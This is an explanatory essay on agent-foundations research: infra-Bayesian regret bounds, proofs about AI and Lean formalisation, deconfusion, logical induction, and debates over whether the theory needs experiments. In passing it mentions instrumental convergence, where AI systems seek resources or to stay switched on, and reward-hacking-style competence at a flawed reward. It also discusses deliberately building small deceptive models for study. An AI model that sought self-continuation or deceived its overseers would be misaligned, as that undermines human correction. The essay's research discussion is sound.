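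A sensible learner answers "on or off" for the first √N presses of each button. If the light has never failed by then, the learner switches to "on", and it switches back if the light later fails. On the special button, it is too cautious at most √N times. At most √N other buttons can receive that many presses in N rounds, and the learner makes at most one overconfident prediction on each. So it makes at most 2√N mistakes, or 200 in 10,000 rounds. Kosoy proves that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than √N.

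The paper assumes a finite set of possible answers, hypotheses without noise, and realizability. The research programme is meant to escape realizability, but the assumption is weaker here than usual because a hypothesis only has to describe what may happen. For example, a hypothesis about a car can describe how fast it can accelerate and leave out what the driver wants. Kosoy lists the fully non-realizable case as an open problem and reports that preliminary attempts suggest the classical methods do not work on it.

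Kosoy presented the paper at COLT in June 2026, in a session on bandits and online learning listed in the *Conference Program*. Two appearances at this conference are good evidence that learning theorists outside the research programme find the mathematics sound and interesting. Its referees don't have to decide whether a theorem helps with alignment, so acceptance is much weaker evidence that it does.

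There is also some evidence that the work accumulates. In 2023 Kosoy named several next steps for infra-Bayesian learning, including a result for full reinforcement learning that would cover an earlier bound for robust environments, and an analysis of the bandit problem's computational complexity. Appel and Kosoy have since supplied the reinforcement learning result, and Kosoy and Pathak have begun the complexity analysis. The later papers also use the earlier ones and improve on their bounds. This is stronger evidence than completing items on the programme's own list, which a programme could do without making progress.

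### Why prove anything about an AI?

Kosoy thinks a proof of safety helps because people then only have to be confident in its assumptions, which are written down. Without a proof, the argument that a design is safe is a series of plausible steps, any of which may be wrong or depend on something unstated. She doesn't think a proof makes safety certain, since the assumptions may not hold in the actual system. She compares this to cryptography, where a provably secure protocol won't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. Checking the assumptions may require physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology.

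The comparison with cryptography is helpful, but it makes agent theory look slightly stronger than it is. Cryptographers typically assume that a particular calculation is hard, and anyone can try to refute that assumption by doing the calculation. It is less clear how to refute an assumption about the mathematical form of a person's values.

Kosoy also suggests judging a theory as a whole by starting from plausible assumptions and trying to build on them. If the theory is rich, fits together with other bodies of knowledge, explains things, and is useful in practice, that is evidence that it is on the right track. She uses this approach to defend expected utility, the standard measure of how good a gamble is. Some theorems derive it from a few axioms about rational choice, and critics attack the axioms one by one. Kosoy thinks these attacks miss the point, because the better argument for expected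 utility is everything people have built on it, including game theory and control theory.

Infra-Bayesianism does fairly well by these signs, except that it has not yet helped anyone build or check an AI. It began as an answer to non-realizability, but it can also represent environments in which somebody predicts the agent's choice and acts on the prediction. Kosoy does not see how the alternatives could do this. Ambiguous online learning turned out to include, essentially as a special case, an older problem called apple tasting, in which a learner finds out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. Nobody set out to make these things fit, so their fit is some evidence for the theory.

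In 2026 Kosoy responded to a question about the danger that her group might decide on its own that it had solved alignment and then build a superintelligence. She said she hopes to build one based on her theory, or a later form of it, but only under several conditions. The theory would have to be much more developed. Its assumptions would need theoretical support from a simple and intuitive core, implications that people had studied in detail and found convincing, and ties to physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. They would also need practical support from scaled-down models that researchers had built and examined with interpretability tools derived from the theory. Finally, waiting for still stronger evidence would have to be infeasible because other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause.

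Even in the programme that values proof most, a proof is only part of what would justify acting. Only the condition about other projects concerns competition, and meeting it would not make the theory any more likely to be true. Kosoy would support a global moratorium that also applied to her own group. Without one, she does not promise to wait for an academic consensus, which she expects will never come.

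### Do the assumptions do all the work?

A critic could say that a theorem achieves little if it moves all the doubt into its assumptions, because anyone can prove that an AI is safe by assuming enough about it.

The definition of robust regret shows why this objection is partly right. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and consider the hypothesis that anything may happen. This hypothesis is certainly true, but under it the worst-case reward is 0 whatever the agent does. The benchmark is therefore 0, and every agent has no regret, even one that acts at random. The hypotheses that matter lie between this one and a complete description of the world. They are true, but also specific enough to give a meaningful guarantee. A regret bound alone does not establish that the agent's hypothesis class contains any of them. Realizability is a much weaker assumption in this framework, but some of the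 old difficulty now lies in choosing the hypotheses.

The standard assumptions also leave out much of what people fear. Learning theorists exclude traps or confine them to one episode. The reward in these theorems depends on what the agent observes, but people care about things they never observe, such as how many people suffer from malaria. Kosoy calls this the problem of value ontology and lists it among the gaps in AIXI. Until somebody solves this problem, a regret bound mostly measures competence, and competence at earning a flawed reward is dangerous because of Goodhart's law.

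Even so, the theorems can establish things that are not obvious from their assumptions. It took a proof to show that replacing a ball with a simplex turns a tractable problem into an NP-hard one, and so that a small change in the assumptions can matter. A new theorem also improves on an old one if it reaches the same conclusion from weaker assumptions, such as no longer requiring a learner to have an exact model of everyone it meets. Critics and supporters can agree on that while disagreeing about how much work remains.

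It is reasonable to count a theorem as progress if it replaces an assumption known to be false with one that might be true of a real AI. Infra-Bayesianism does this when it replaces exact hypotheses with partial ones. It has not yet replaced the assumption that the environment has no traps, meaning mistakes an agent can't recover from, and only a narrow class of bandit problems has an algorithm fast enough to meet this test.

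### What is a proof worth when AI can supply it?

Until recently a hard theorem was also evidence of effort and skill, since few people could prove one. OpenAI's October 2026 batch contained 722 papers, about 45% of them with code in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers over a sign error, and that none of the three had Lean code.

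Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, points out that Lean checks whether a proof establishes a statement, not whether the statement means what people think it means. Its example looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempted proof, but it still accepts the statement as meaningful.

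A true statement that isn't the one somebody wanted is harder to notice. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. For instance, one paper proves an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the Lean code covers only one of its corollaries. Statements can also be very long. The AI company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry, and it needs about 5,600 lines of definitions to state the theorem.

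The theory of agents is more prone to this problem than number theory is. Mathematicians agree on what Fermat's Last Theorem means, so a careful reader can catch a mistake in a formal statement of it, but they don't agree on what "agent" or "aligned" means. If an AI produced a machine-checked proof that every system satisfying some definition is safe, checking the proof in Lean would not show whether the definition was the right one.

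Some mathematicians doubt that correctness is the main point of a formal proof. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. They cite the verification of Fermat's Last Theorem by Anthropic's model Claude, which took 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean code, and they expect this code to have little lasting value. Nobody seriously doubted the theorem, and people formalise mathematics to understand it better, connect its branches and improve its concepts.

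For alignment this is only half true. Avigad and colleagues themselves describe a case where correctness mattered more. OpenAI produced solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that become infinite in finite time. Avigad and colleagues found the written proof mostly incomprehensible, but they have little doubt that it is correct because it came with a Lean version. Such a proof about an AI design would be extremely valuable even if no human could follow it, as long as people understood the definitions and had good reason to believe the assumptions. But a theorist who wants to clear up a confusion gains very little from a proof that nobody understands.

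In May 2026, some alignment researchers saw reason for hope in AI's progress in mathematics. They expected AI to be close to superhuman at well-specified mathematical problems by early 2027, before it could automate AI research as a whole. If so, there may be a period when guarantees about AI are easy to produce but AI itself is not yet advancing at full speed. They argued that this would help safety more than capabilities, because developers can improve capabilities by trial and error, whereas a safety method has to work every time.

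The most serious reply was that there are hardly any well-defined mathematical problems whose solutions would help much. In most of science and philosophy, reducing a question to precise mathematics is most of the work, and nobody has a systematic method for it. Optimists answered that this part also goes faster when proofs take little effort, since a theorist can propose a definition, find out within hours what follows from it, and try another. Both points seem right to me, and they describe different stages of the same work.

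Kosoy and Pathak's paper is an example from the theory of agents. Over months of work, including many brainstorming sessions with OpenAI's models, they chose the setting, proved most of the hardness results themselves, and found an algorithm with regret of about T^(2/3). They then gave their notes to GPT-6 Astra, which improved the bound to about √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that lowers the bound from 10,000 to 1,000.

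The improvement required a new idea about the algorithm, so the model did more than fill in the details of a proof. The earlier learner plays an arm for a fixed number of rounds before it revises its beliefs. The improved one keeps a running score of how badly the outcomes fit its beliefs, and stops playing the arm as soon as the misfit is large enough. But people had already made the question precise by deciding what the learner should know, what nature may do and what counts as regret. Those decisions determine whether the result is relevant to alignment.

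Choosing definitions and checking whether the assumptions hold in real systems therefore now look like the scarcer work. Kosoy's programme is better placed than most to benefit from easier proofs, because it has a long list of questions that are already precise or nearly so. Easier proofs also change how much weight her signs of a good theory deserve. When every theorem took months, a rich theory was impressive because people rarely developed one from bad assumptions. An AI may be able to derive hundreds of theorems from almost any consistent set of definitions, so richness alone will count for less. Unexpected connections with other fields, and results that help someone build or check an AI, will be harder to produce in bulk.

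## When does a change of concepts count as an answer?

A theorem about agents is only as good as its definitions, and MIRI's researchers came to think that finding the right concepts was most of the problem. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, argued in a 2018 MIRI statement for deconfusion, which aims to make it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

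One of Soares's examples is infinity. As a ten-year-old he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to give 8 = 0. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. By the age of 20 he no longer had the problem, because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others developed after 1700. In Cantor's theory, two collections have the same size if their members can be paired off exactly. The whole numbers from 9 upwards pair off with all the whole numbers (9 with 1, 10 with 2, and so on), so eight extra members make no difference to the size. But "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer. Removing all the whole numbers from the whole numbers leaves nothing, while removing only those from 9 upwards leaves eight, even though the two removed collections are the same size.

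Soares could benefit from Cantor's work without being as clever as Cantor. He thinks this is typical, and that a field grows quickly once people can pass its ideas on accurately. Archimedes solved problems that now belong to calculus, but nobody turned his intuitions into a general method for well over a thousand years. Michael Faraday recorded his understanding of electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, and James Clerk Maxwell read them and put that understanding into a few equations.

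Soares expects that people can build very powerful AI without deconfusion, just as evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything. He puts deconfusion before solutions because he doubts that anyone can aim such an AI at a chosen task using today's concepts of "optimisation" and "aiming". For instance, people don't worry that AlphaGo, which plays Go, will take over the world, partly because it reasons only about a Go board. But it is hard to say what it would mean to reason about the world instead. A prehistoric hunter who believed that spirits filled the forest was reasoning about the world, even though much of the hunter's model was false, while a chess program with a perfect model of the board is not. Soares could not explain this difference, and a developer would need to explain it before testing for it.

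He also admitted that people would have to judge MIRI's progress mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. In the same statement, he announced that MIRI would keep most of its new research private by default. This is hard to reconcile with his own examples, because if a good concept is one that other people can pick up and use, nobody outside MIRI could check whether it had found any. Dovetail's researchers write in *Deconfusion* that people in agent foundations have strong intuitions about which objects they should be able to define, but have not yet managed to define them.

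### How mathematicians agreed on what computation is

A clear example of success comes from outside the field. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical method that would determine whether any given statement of formal logic is valid. Finding such a method would have needed no new concepts, because everybody could recognise a mechanical method, such as long division. But proving that there was none required a claim about all possible mechanical methods, and nobody had defined what those were.

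Within a few years there were several definitions. Alonzo Church used a notation for building functions out of simpler functions. Kurt Gödel, following a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, used systems of equations. Alan Turing imagined a clerk working with pencil and paper, who can distinguish only finitely many symbols, has only finitely many states of mind, and sees only a small part of the paper at a time. A simple machine could do everything such a clerk does. Church and Stephen Kleene proved that the first two definitions cover exactly the same functions, and Turing proved that his machines compute these functions too.

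This agreement was strong evidence, because the definitions look nothing like each other and their inventors had no reason to expect them to match. It was not conclusive, since the definitions could all have left out the same thing. Gödel had found Church's proposal unsatisfactory, and Turing's analysis of the clerk convinced him. Nobody can strictly prove that the definition is right, because it is meant to capture an informal idea, but in 90 years nobody has found a mechanical method that it leaves out.

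The definition also made some questions answerable. Church and Turing used it in 1936 to show that the method Hilbert and Ackermann had asked for does not exist. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no method can determine, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has whole-number solutions, which was another of Hilbert's problems. Neither result could have been stated properly in 1900.

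### Probabilities for unproved statements

The best-developed attempt at something similar in agent foundations is logical induction. It concerns a kind of uncertainty that probability theory does not allow.

Suppose a computer prints 1 if a hidden coin landed heads. We can't find out the result by thinking. Now suppose it prints 1 if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. We may be just as uncertain, but we could find out by calculating, without observing anything new. A sensible person who hasn't done the calculation would say there is about a 10% chance that the digit is a 7.

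Probability theory doesn't allow a reasoner to give a probability of 10% to the claim that the digit is a 7. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, the claim is a mathematical truth, so it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. An ideal reasoner therefore has to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the reasoner must give the claim probability 0. For the same reason, a mathematician could not think the Riemann hypothesis was merely probable before anyone had proved it.

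The statistician I. J. Good had noticed the problem by 1950. Some later writers applied the rule only once somebody had proved the implication, but they still needed to say what the probabilities should be before then. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at MIRI, describes a further obstacle that affects most of theoretical agent research: it was unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution. Researchers had instead collected properties that a good reasoner should have, and the paper lists 17 of them.

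### Prices that nobody can exploit

"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. Each sentence in a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner sets a price P_n(φ) for each sentence φ and has to buy or sell at that price. A price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover publishes more proofs every day.

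A trader is a rule for buying and selling shares in response to the prices. It is efficient if the time needed to work out its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss is possible if it occurs under some way of calling sentences true or false that the published proofs have not yet ruled out. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof comes out on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and gains another 50 cents every day from then on.

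The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A reasoner whose prices meet it is a logical inductor.

This is a weaker form of an old argument for probability theory, in which a rational person's betting odds must not allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the bookmaker a profit. That requirement is too strict, because a bookmaker who has calculated the digit of π can profit from anyone who hasn't. Garrabrant and colleagues limit how much the bookmaker can calculate.

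"Logical Induction" proves that a logical inductor is possible by giving an algorithm for one. The algorithm relies on being able to set prices that keep any single trader from making money. Suppose a trader buys a share when the price is below 70 cents, sells when it is above 70, and trades less and less as the price approaches 70. If the price is exactly 70 cents, this trader does nothing and so earns nothing. With many sentences, the algorithm raises the price of whatever the trader would buy, lowers the price of whatever it would sell, and looks for prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist if the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices. At these prices, the trader can buy shares only for a full dollar and sell them only for nothing, and neither makes money.

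There are infinitely many efficient traders, so the algorithm combines them into one. It goes through every pair of a program and a time limit, adding one trader each day. It includes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget and stops each copy from losing more than its budget. Trader k with a budget of b dollars gets the weight 2^(−k−b), so the total weighted losses of the copies cannot exceed $2. If any trader could make unlimited profits, the combination could too, because the others would cost it at most $2. But every day the algorithm chooses prices at which the combination can gain almost nothing, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

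### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to have two properties from their list: a computer can run it, and nobody can exploit it in practice. They prove that ten others follow. Most of the proofs show that if the prices lacked the property, some simple trader could get rich.

If a sentence is priced at 30 cents and its negation at 50 cents, a trader can buy both for 80 cents. One of them must pay $1, so the trader makes 20 cents without knowing what the sentence means. Opportunities like this therefore have to disappear, and in the limit the prices obey the laws of probability.

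Logical inductors also learn patterns long before the theorem prover confirms them. Suppose an efficient program produces one theorem a day, some with enormously long proofs. A trader could buy one share of a new theorem priced below 95 cents, wait for the proof, and then repeat, earning at least five cents a share. The price on day n of that day's theorem must therefore approach $1 as n grows, however late the proof arrives. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them. If there is no efficient way to predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

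The most surprising property concerns sentences about their own prices, such as "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". At 40 cents the sentence is true and everyone should buy, while at 60 cents it is false and everyone should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. Because their orders have to change continuously, there is a price very close to 50 cents at which they stop trading. With one such sentence for each day, the prices approach 50 cents, and no efficient trader can predict which side of 50 the next price will fall on.

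### What the result leaves out

Logical inductors are too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues write of "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds", and the second problem affects every logical inductor. Nobody can compute, for each theorem, a day after which its price will stay above 99 cents. Such dates, together with similar ones for 99.9 cents and so on, would give a mechanical way to tell theorems from non-theorems, and Church and Turing showed that no such method exists.

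The theory also doesn't cover decisions. A logical inductor can't focus on the one conjecture that matters for a choice somebody has to make today. It also isn't guaranteed to give sensible answers about what would follow if a false statement were true. An agent that knows its own program needs such answers to work out what would happen if that program chose differently, a question functional decision theory is meant to answer.

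Andrew Critch, one of the paper's five authors, wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) with David Krueger. It points out two further gaps: the theory sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited computing power can achieve, and it gives no useful estimate of how much computation a given task needs. A developer worried about an AI's abilities would want to know both.

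Other researchers have since worked on some of the missing parts. Oesterheld (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, studies how agents that can't work out every logical truth should make decisions. The agent faces a series of decisions, such as bets on digits of π or games against other agents. Roughly, it is rational if it keeps testing every efficiently computable hypothesis and follows those whose predictions of high reward hold up. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, suggests a use for logical induction. Some programs can cooperate in a game by reading each other's code and proving that the other will cooperate, but they either find a proof or don't. A logical inductor could estimate how likely the other program is to cooperate while the search for a proof continues.

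### A dissolved confusion or a restated one?

In a play by Molière, a would-be doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep. The answer introduces a new term but doesn't explain why opium has this effect. New mathematics can have the same fault, which is harder to notice because the mathematics may be difficult and correct.

Three observable signs would suggest that a confusion is really gone, and the theory of computation has all three: people who used to disagree now agree, they can pose and answer new questions, and they can point to the mistake in an old paradox.

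Logical induction does best at resolving paradoxes. We can now say that the argument gets from "rational people avoid Dutch books" to "rational people know every digit of π" by putting no limit on the bookmaker's calculations. Some of the credit belongs to Ian Hacking, who called for a weaker standard in 1967, and Ellery Eells, who did so again in 1990. Garrabrant and colleagues added a precise standard and a proof that a computer can meet it. The work on their list of properties also exposed a mistake in what people had hoped for. No computable method can have logically consistent beliefs in the limit and also approach certainty in every general law for which it sees more and more examples and never an exception, even though that certainty seems reasonable.

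Logical induction has also raised new questions. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves asked how a logical inductor's running time trades off against the speed at which its prices settle, and Oesterheld and Levine have asked others. But nobody has used logical induction to settle a question that was already famous, as Church and Turing did with their definition.

Logical induction does worst on agreement. Specialists have taken the work seriously, and Garrabrant and colleagues presented a shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), at TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge. But Levine introduces logical induction to mathematicians as only "one answer" to the problem, and some researchers use different tools for related problems. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies prediction with a reflective oracle, the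 imaginary device in MIRI's enlarged version of AIXI. For example, a user might ask the oracle whether a program, which may itself consult the oracle, prints 1 with a probability above 50%. If the probability is exactly 50%, the oracle may answer at random.

In both approaches, the paradoxes disappear because nothing has to give a definite answer exactly at the threshold. Both also learn partial patterns. Kusum proves that a predictor with access to the device can learn, for example, that every second bit repeats the one before it, even if the remaining bits follow no rule it could compute. A trader in a logical inductor can likewise profit from one small regularity while ignoring everything else. These similarities are a little like the convergence of the 1930s, but much weaker, because the two definitions can't be fully equivalent. A computer can run a logical inductor, but no computer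 can run the device exactly.

Soares thought logical induction gave a clue about why people say "probably" when they talk about mathematics, but not a full account of how such reasoning works. That still seems about right. Logical induction is more than a restatement, because it shows where an old argument fails and what can replace it, but it is not yet the accepted analysis of this kind of reasoning.

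### Is everyone confused about agency?

People in agent foundations often say "we are confused about agency", usually as a reason to delay advanced AI until the theory is better. Cole Wyeth, who works on AIXI, criticises the phrase in *We are confused about agency*. He thinks it has partly become a way to signal group membership. If "we" means everyone, anyone who says it needs to know a great deal about what everyone has already worked out.

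Statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory all help explain agents, and they share powerful concepts such as probability. Wyeth suspects that these are enough to explain most of what people need to understand. He compares agency to life. Biologists know some general principles, such as evolution, and a great variety of mechanisms, some of them still puzzling, but it would be odd to say they are confused about life. He is about 65% confident that "confused" is the wrong word for the state of knowledge about agency.

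Wyeth does accept that there are particular confusions, and wants researchers to choose those that matter for safety. Two examples are what it would mean for a powerful learning system to store its knowledge in a form that people can read, and what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it. He sees the first as a question about whether people can trust the AI, and the second as a question about whether the AI trusts them. He makes an exception for Kosoy and Appel, who he thinks are attacking the general problem directly and are good at it.

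Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, replied that biologists also had an extensive literature before Darwin. After Linnaeus classified plants and animals, a biologist might have thought the subject was in good order. Even in 1900, biologists did not know about the networks in which genes switch each other on and off. People who lack a concept usually don't notice that it is missing. This is a good reason not to rely on a feeling of clarity, but it applies to every science at every time, so it can't show that the theory of agency is in an especially bad state. Wyeth suspects that the theory is already more formal and unified than biology was in 1800, though he says he doesn't know the history well enough to be sure.

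Another commenter compared the situation to physics before Einstein, arguing that the anomalies in expected utility theory point to an undiscovered, better theory. Wyeth replied that a neat theory of agents with limited computing power may not exist, and that making AI safe is an engineering goal, more like landing on the Moon than discovering relativity. A third commenter wanted the clarity of a nuclear engineer, who can calculate a power station's output and radiation in advance and prepare for possible failures. Wyeth did not object to that aim but thought "confused about agency" was an imprecise way to express it.

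The most important disagreement is about whether researchers can solve the particular problems separately. Wyeth thinks that if the goal is trust, it is a mistake to aim at understanding what a mind is. Benson-Tilsen replies that a sufficiently capable mind can change itself, so anyone studying one of its features needs to know whether that feature will last. He doesn't think anyone can know this without understanding minds much better in general. If he is right, a theory of correction might describe an AI accurately when developers switch it on and be useless a year later.

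Logical induction gives Wyeth some support. It began with one specific confusion and a list of requirements that people had collected over decades, so we can say which requirements it meets. No such list exists for "agency", and it is hard to see how anyone could tell that the general confusion had ended. The history of computation favours Benson-Tilsen. Hilbert and Ackermann's question was also specific, but Church and Turing could answer it only with a definition that covered every possible computation. Nobody knows yet whether explaining how one system lets another correct it requires an equally general answer.

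## Does a theory of agents have to be tested by experiment?

Turing worked out what computation is without running an experiment. Altair thinks theorists can do the same for agents, and in *Agent foundations* he writes that he finds it hard even to think how an experiment would be relevant to his work. He spends his time reading mathematics, pacing around and trying to prove theorems. His argument has three premises:

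- What makes something an agent does not depend on what it is made of, so a theorist can study agency without studying any particular machine.
- Powerful agents do not exist yet, and current AI models do not show what he wants to understand.
- Theorists already have the facts they need, but do not yet understand them.

Chemists observe how substances behave and look for the laws that explain it. Altair thinks that in the study of AI, people already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the rules by which learning algorithms adjust a network, and want to know what follows from them. For example, they want to know what fraction of AI systems will show instrumental convergence, meaning that the systems seek things that help with almost any goal, such as money or staying switched on. He thinks existing knowledge already settles such questions, just as axioms settle whether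 a conjecture is true. Nobody could have worked out chemistry this way, because everyday experience fits many different theories of matter. But Altair thinks decades of living and intensive discussion with other researchers have given him enough experience of agents to reason about them this way.

Even people who know all the laws governing a system may have to observe it to learn how it behaves. In John Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die by a rule that takes a few sentences to state. One pattern, the glider, moves across the grid forever. Conway's group discovered it while following another pattern step by step, although in principle they could have deduced it from the rule. Experiments on trained networks could help theorists in the same way.

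Altair narrowed his claim in the comments. By "experiments" he meant things like running PyTorch, a software library for training neural networks, not every way of checking a theory against reality. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions match the world, and he plans to look for applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. After more than three years he did not have such a theory, and he would not be surprised if it took a few more. So he accepts that the theory must eventually be checked against reality, but thinks it is too early for experiments to help.

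### Turing, cosmology and nuclear physics

Altair first described Turing as trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two commenters doubted this, and one cited Andrew Hodges's biography, in which Turing's machines are a tool for answering Hilbert's question about logic. Altair replied that he was not very confident in his version. The correction makes the comparison with Turing less encouraging, because Turing had a precise yes-or-no question to answer and Altair does not.

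Altair also thinks that people in Charles Babbage's time, the 19th century, could have worked out the theory of computation if they had needed it. Archimedes could not have, because nothing in his life would have led him to the idea of a computing machine. We don't know whether today's theorists are missing a concept, as Archimedes was. If they are, they might get it from studying new kinds of AI.

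Cosmologists developed a precise theory of the early universe without being able to experiment on it, but they did have new observations to test it against. In the 1950s the Big Bang theory had a serious rival, the steady state theory, in which the universe has always looked much the same. In 1965 astronomers reported faint microwave radiation coming from every direction, which Big Bang theorists had predicted and the steady state theory could not easily explain.

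Nuclear physics is Altair's best comparison, because physicists got their first reactions and explosions mostly right on the first try. Nobody had ever detonated a bomb of the design dropped on Hiroshima, but physicists had measured how uranium behaves, and Enrico Fermi's group had built about thirty smaller piles of uranium and graphite before starting the first reactor in 1942. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing, and knowing the general laws of physics had not been enough to reveal the mistake.

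### The theories nobody remembers

In the longest comment under *Agent foundations*, an anonymous critic who does not work on AI safety argues that people remember the elegant theories that succeeded and forget the rest. The critic cites a favourite story about Einstein. Einstein said that if observations had contradicted general relativity, he would have felt sorry for God, because the theory was correct.

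Selective memory could badly mislead people about how often elegant theories are right. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 elegant theories describe the world correctly, and people remember all 10 of those but only 10 of the 990 failures. Half of the theories they remember were right, so elegance looks like a fairly good sign of truth, even though only 1% of elegant theories are right.

The commenter who replied that most experiments are also forgotten listed founding ideas that came from thought. These included Galileo's concept of instantaneous velocity, Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material was an "aperiodic crystal", an ordered structure that does not simply repeat.

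The critic answered that experiments are supposed to eliminate most theories. Without them, a theorist can keep proving correct theorems about the wrong thing without finding out. This argument is better than the original one because it doesn't depend on how often elegant theories succeed. It fits Schrödinger's case well, since biologists needed X-ray images to work out the structure of DNA, but it doesn't fit Turing's definition of computation, which people came to trust without an experiment because it agreed with other definitions. A theory of agents therefore needs some way to expose its mistakes, but this doesn't have to be an experiment.

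In the dialogue *Empirical vs. Mathematical Joints of Nature* (Elizabeth, 2024), Altair predicts that agent foundations will mature when someone publishes a framework and everyone who reads it thinks it is right. He doesn't expect the framework to win this agreement by predicting a lot of data. His examples are Turing and Claude Shannon, who defined information mathematically.

In the same dialogue, Altair admits that people can feel a confusion has gone even when their beliefs make no sense. Agreement among readers is a weak check if they might all be making the same mistake. Shannon's theory had a further check. His theorems set limits on how much information a noisy channel can carry reliably, so engineers would have noticed if he had defined the wrong quantity.

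### Humans and current AI as test cases

The critic also objects that theorists already have agents to study. Humans are generally intelligent and somewhat agentic, and current AI models are cheap to run. If a theory of agents doesn't help us understand either, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it about superintelligence. A theorist could reply that the theory applies only to much more powerful agents. But the first dangerous AI systems may be as messy as humans, in which case the theory might not apply to them either.

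The critic compares this to the search for room-temperature superconductors, which scientists have good reason to expect and can study before they can make one, partly by experimenting on superconductors that work only in the cold. The critic thinks theorists also lack an important fact, which is how well the word "agent" describes the AI systems they want to make safe. It describes people well in some ways but not in others, and no theorem alone can establish how well it describes a particular network.

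Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared agent foundations to string theory, a proposed theory of fundamental physics that is very hard to test. Showell thought both fields had chosen subjects that experiments can't reach, extreme energies for string theory and idealised superintelligence for agent foundations. Altair replied that he wants a theory that makes "testable predictions about current and near-future systems". That is a good aim, but it is hard to reconcile with his view that current models don't show the phenomenon he is studying. If the finished theory should make predictions about current models, experiments on those models could also help him choose between unfinished theories.

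Altair wrote the post in August 2025, and his claim about current models is now much less plausible. AI systems such as those that translated a codebase and searched Linux for vulnerabilities keep to a goal over many steps, notice when an approach has failed and try another.

These systems still do not show what a superintelligence would do, but much of the theory is supposed to cover agents in general. For example, Dovetail's conjecture that agent-like behaviour probably comes with agent-like structure should apply to a system that can manage a software project. Once theorists have defined both terms, they could look inside many such systems. If most of them lacked the structure, that would be evidence against the conjecture.

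*Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) proposes a more ambitious use of experiments. Researchers would deliberately produce small, contained examples of the things they fear, such as deception, or a trained network that contains an optimiser with its own goal. They would measure these examples and try to derive a general theory from the results. This partly answers Altair's worry about danger, because a weak deceptive model can do little harm. Theory is still needed to explain why results from weak systems should apply to powerful ones. The essay accepts this but argues that theory has usually needed a huge amount of evidence and constant exchange with practice.

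### Is agency as tidy as computation?

Even if theorists developed the theory of computation by thought alone, agency may be a different kind of subject. The critic suspects that computation is unusually easy to formalise, and that Altair assumes agency is similar when he needs to show it.

Mateusz Bagiński, who was more sympathetic to the post, suggested that agency might be more like the complex systems in biology. His example is Kleiber's law, which states that an animal's energy use grows roughly as its mass to the power 3/4. An animal 10,000 times as heavy as another uses about 1,000 times as much energy. From simple geometry one would expect a power of 2/3, because an animal loses heat through its surface. Max Kleiber found the higher figure by measurement in the 1930s. Decades later, Geoffrey West and colleagues knew from the measurement which figure they had to explain, and they derived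 it from the way branching networks supply a body.

Wyeth gives another reason for doubt in the discussion under *We are confused about agency*. Agents invent theories, so a theory of agents has to cover more and more material. If it includes probability, for instance, it is unclear how much of probability theory it should include. Turing didn't have this problem because his clerk only follows instructions.

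In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle draw on anthropology and sociology to dispute the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual. If they are right, the same AI could have more agency in one organisation than in another. Altair's first premise would then be much less useful, because a theorist who could ignore what an agent is made of would still have to account for its surroundings.

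### Possible without data, or not at all?

*Toward a paradigm for agent foundations* (Fernand0, June 2026) calls it a meaningless compromise to say that agent foundations is worth doing but needs more empirical grounding. It argues that if future textbooks include a self-contained network of concepts and proofs about agency, the theory needs data no more than the theory of computation needs physical computers. Otherwise, it argues, agent foundations is not a real subject, and researchers should drop the name and direct their experiments at whatever remains.

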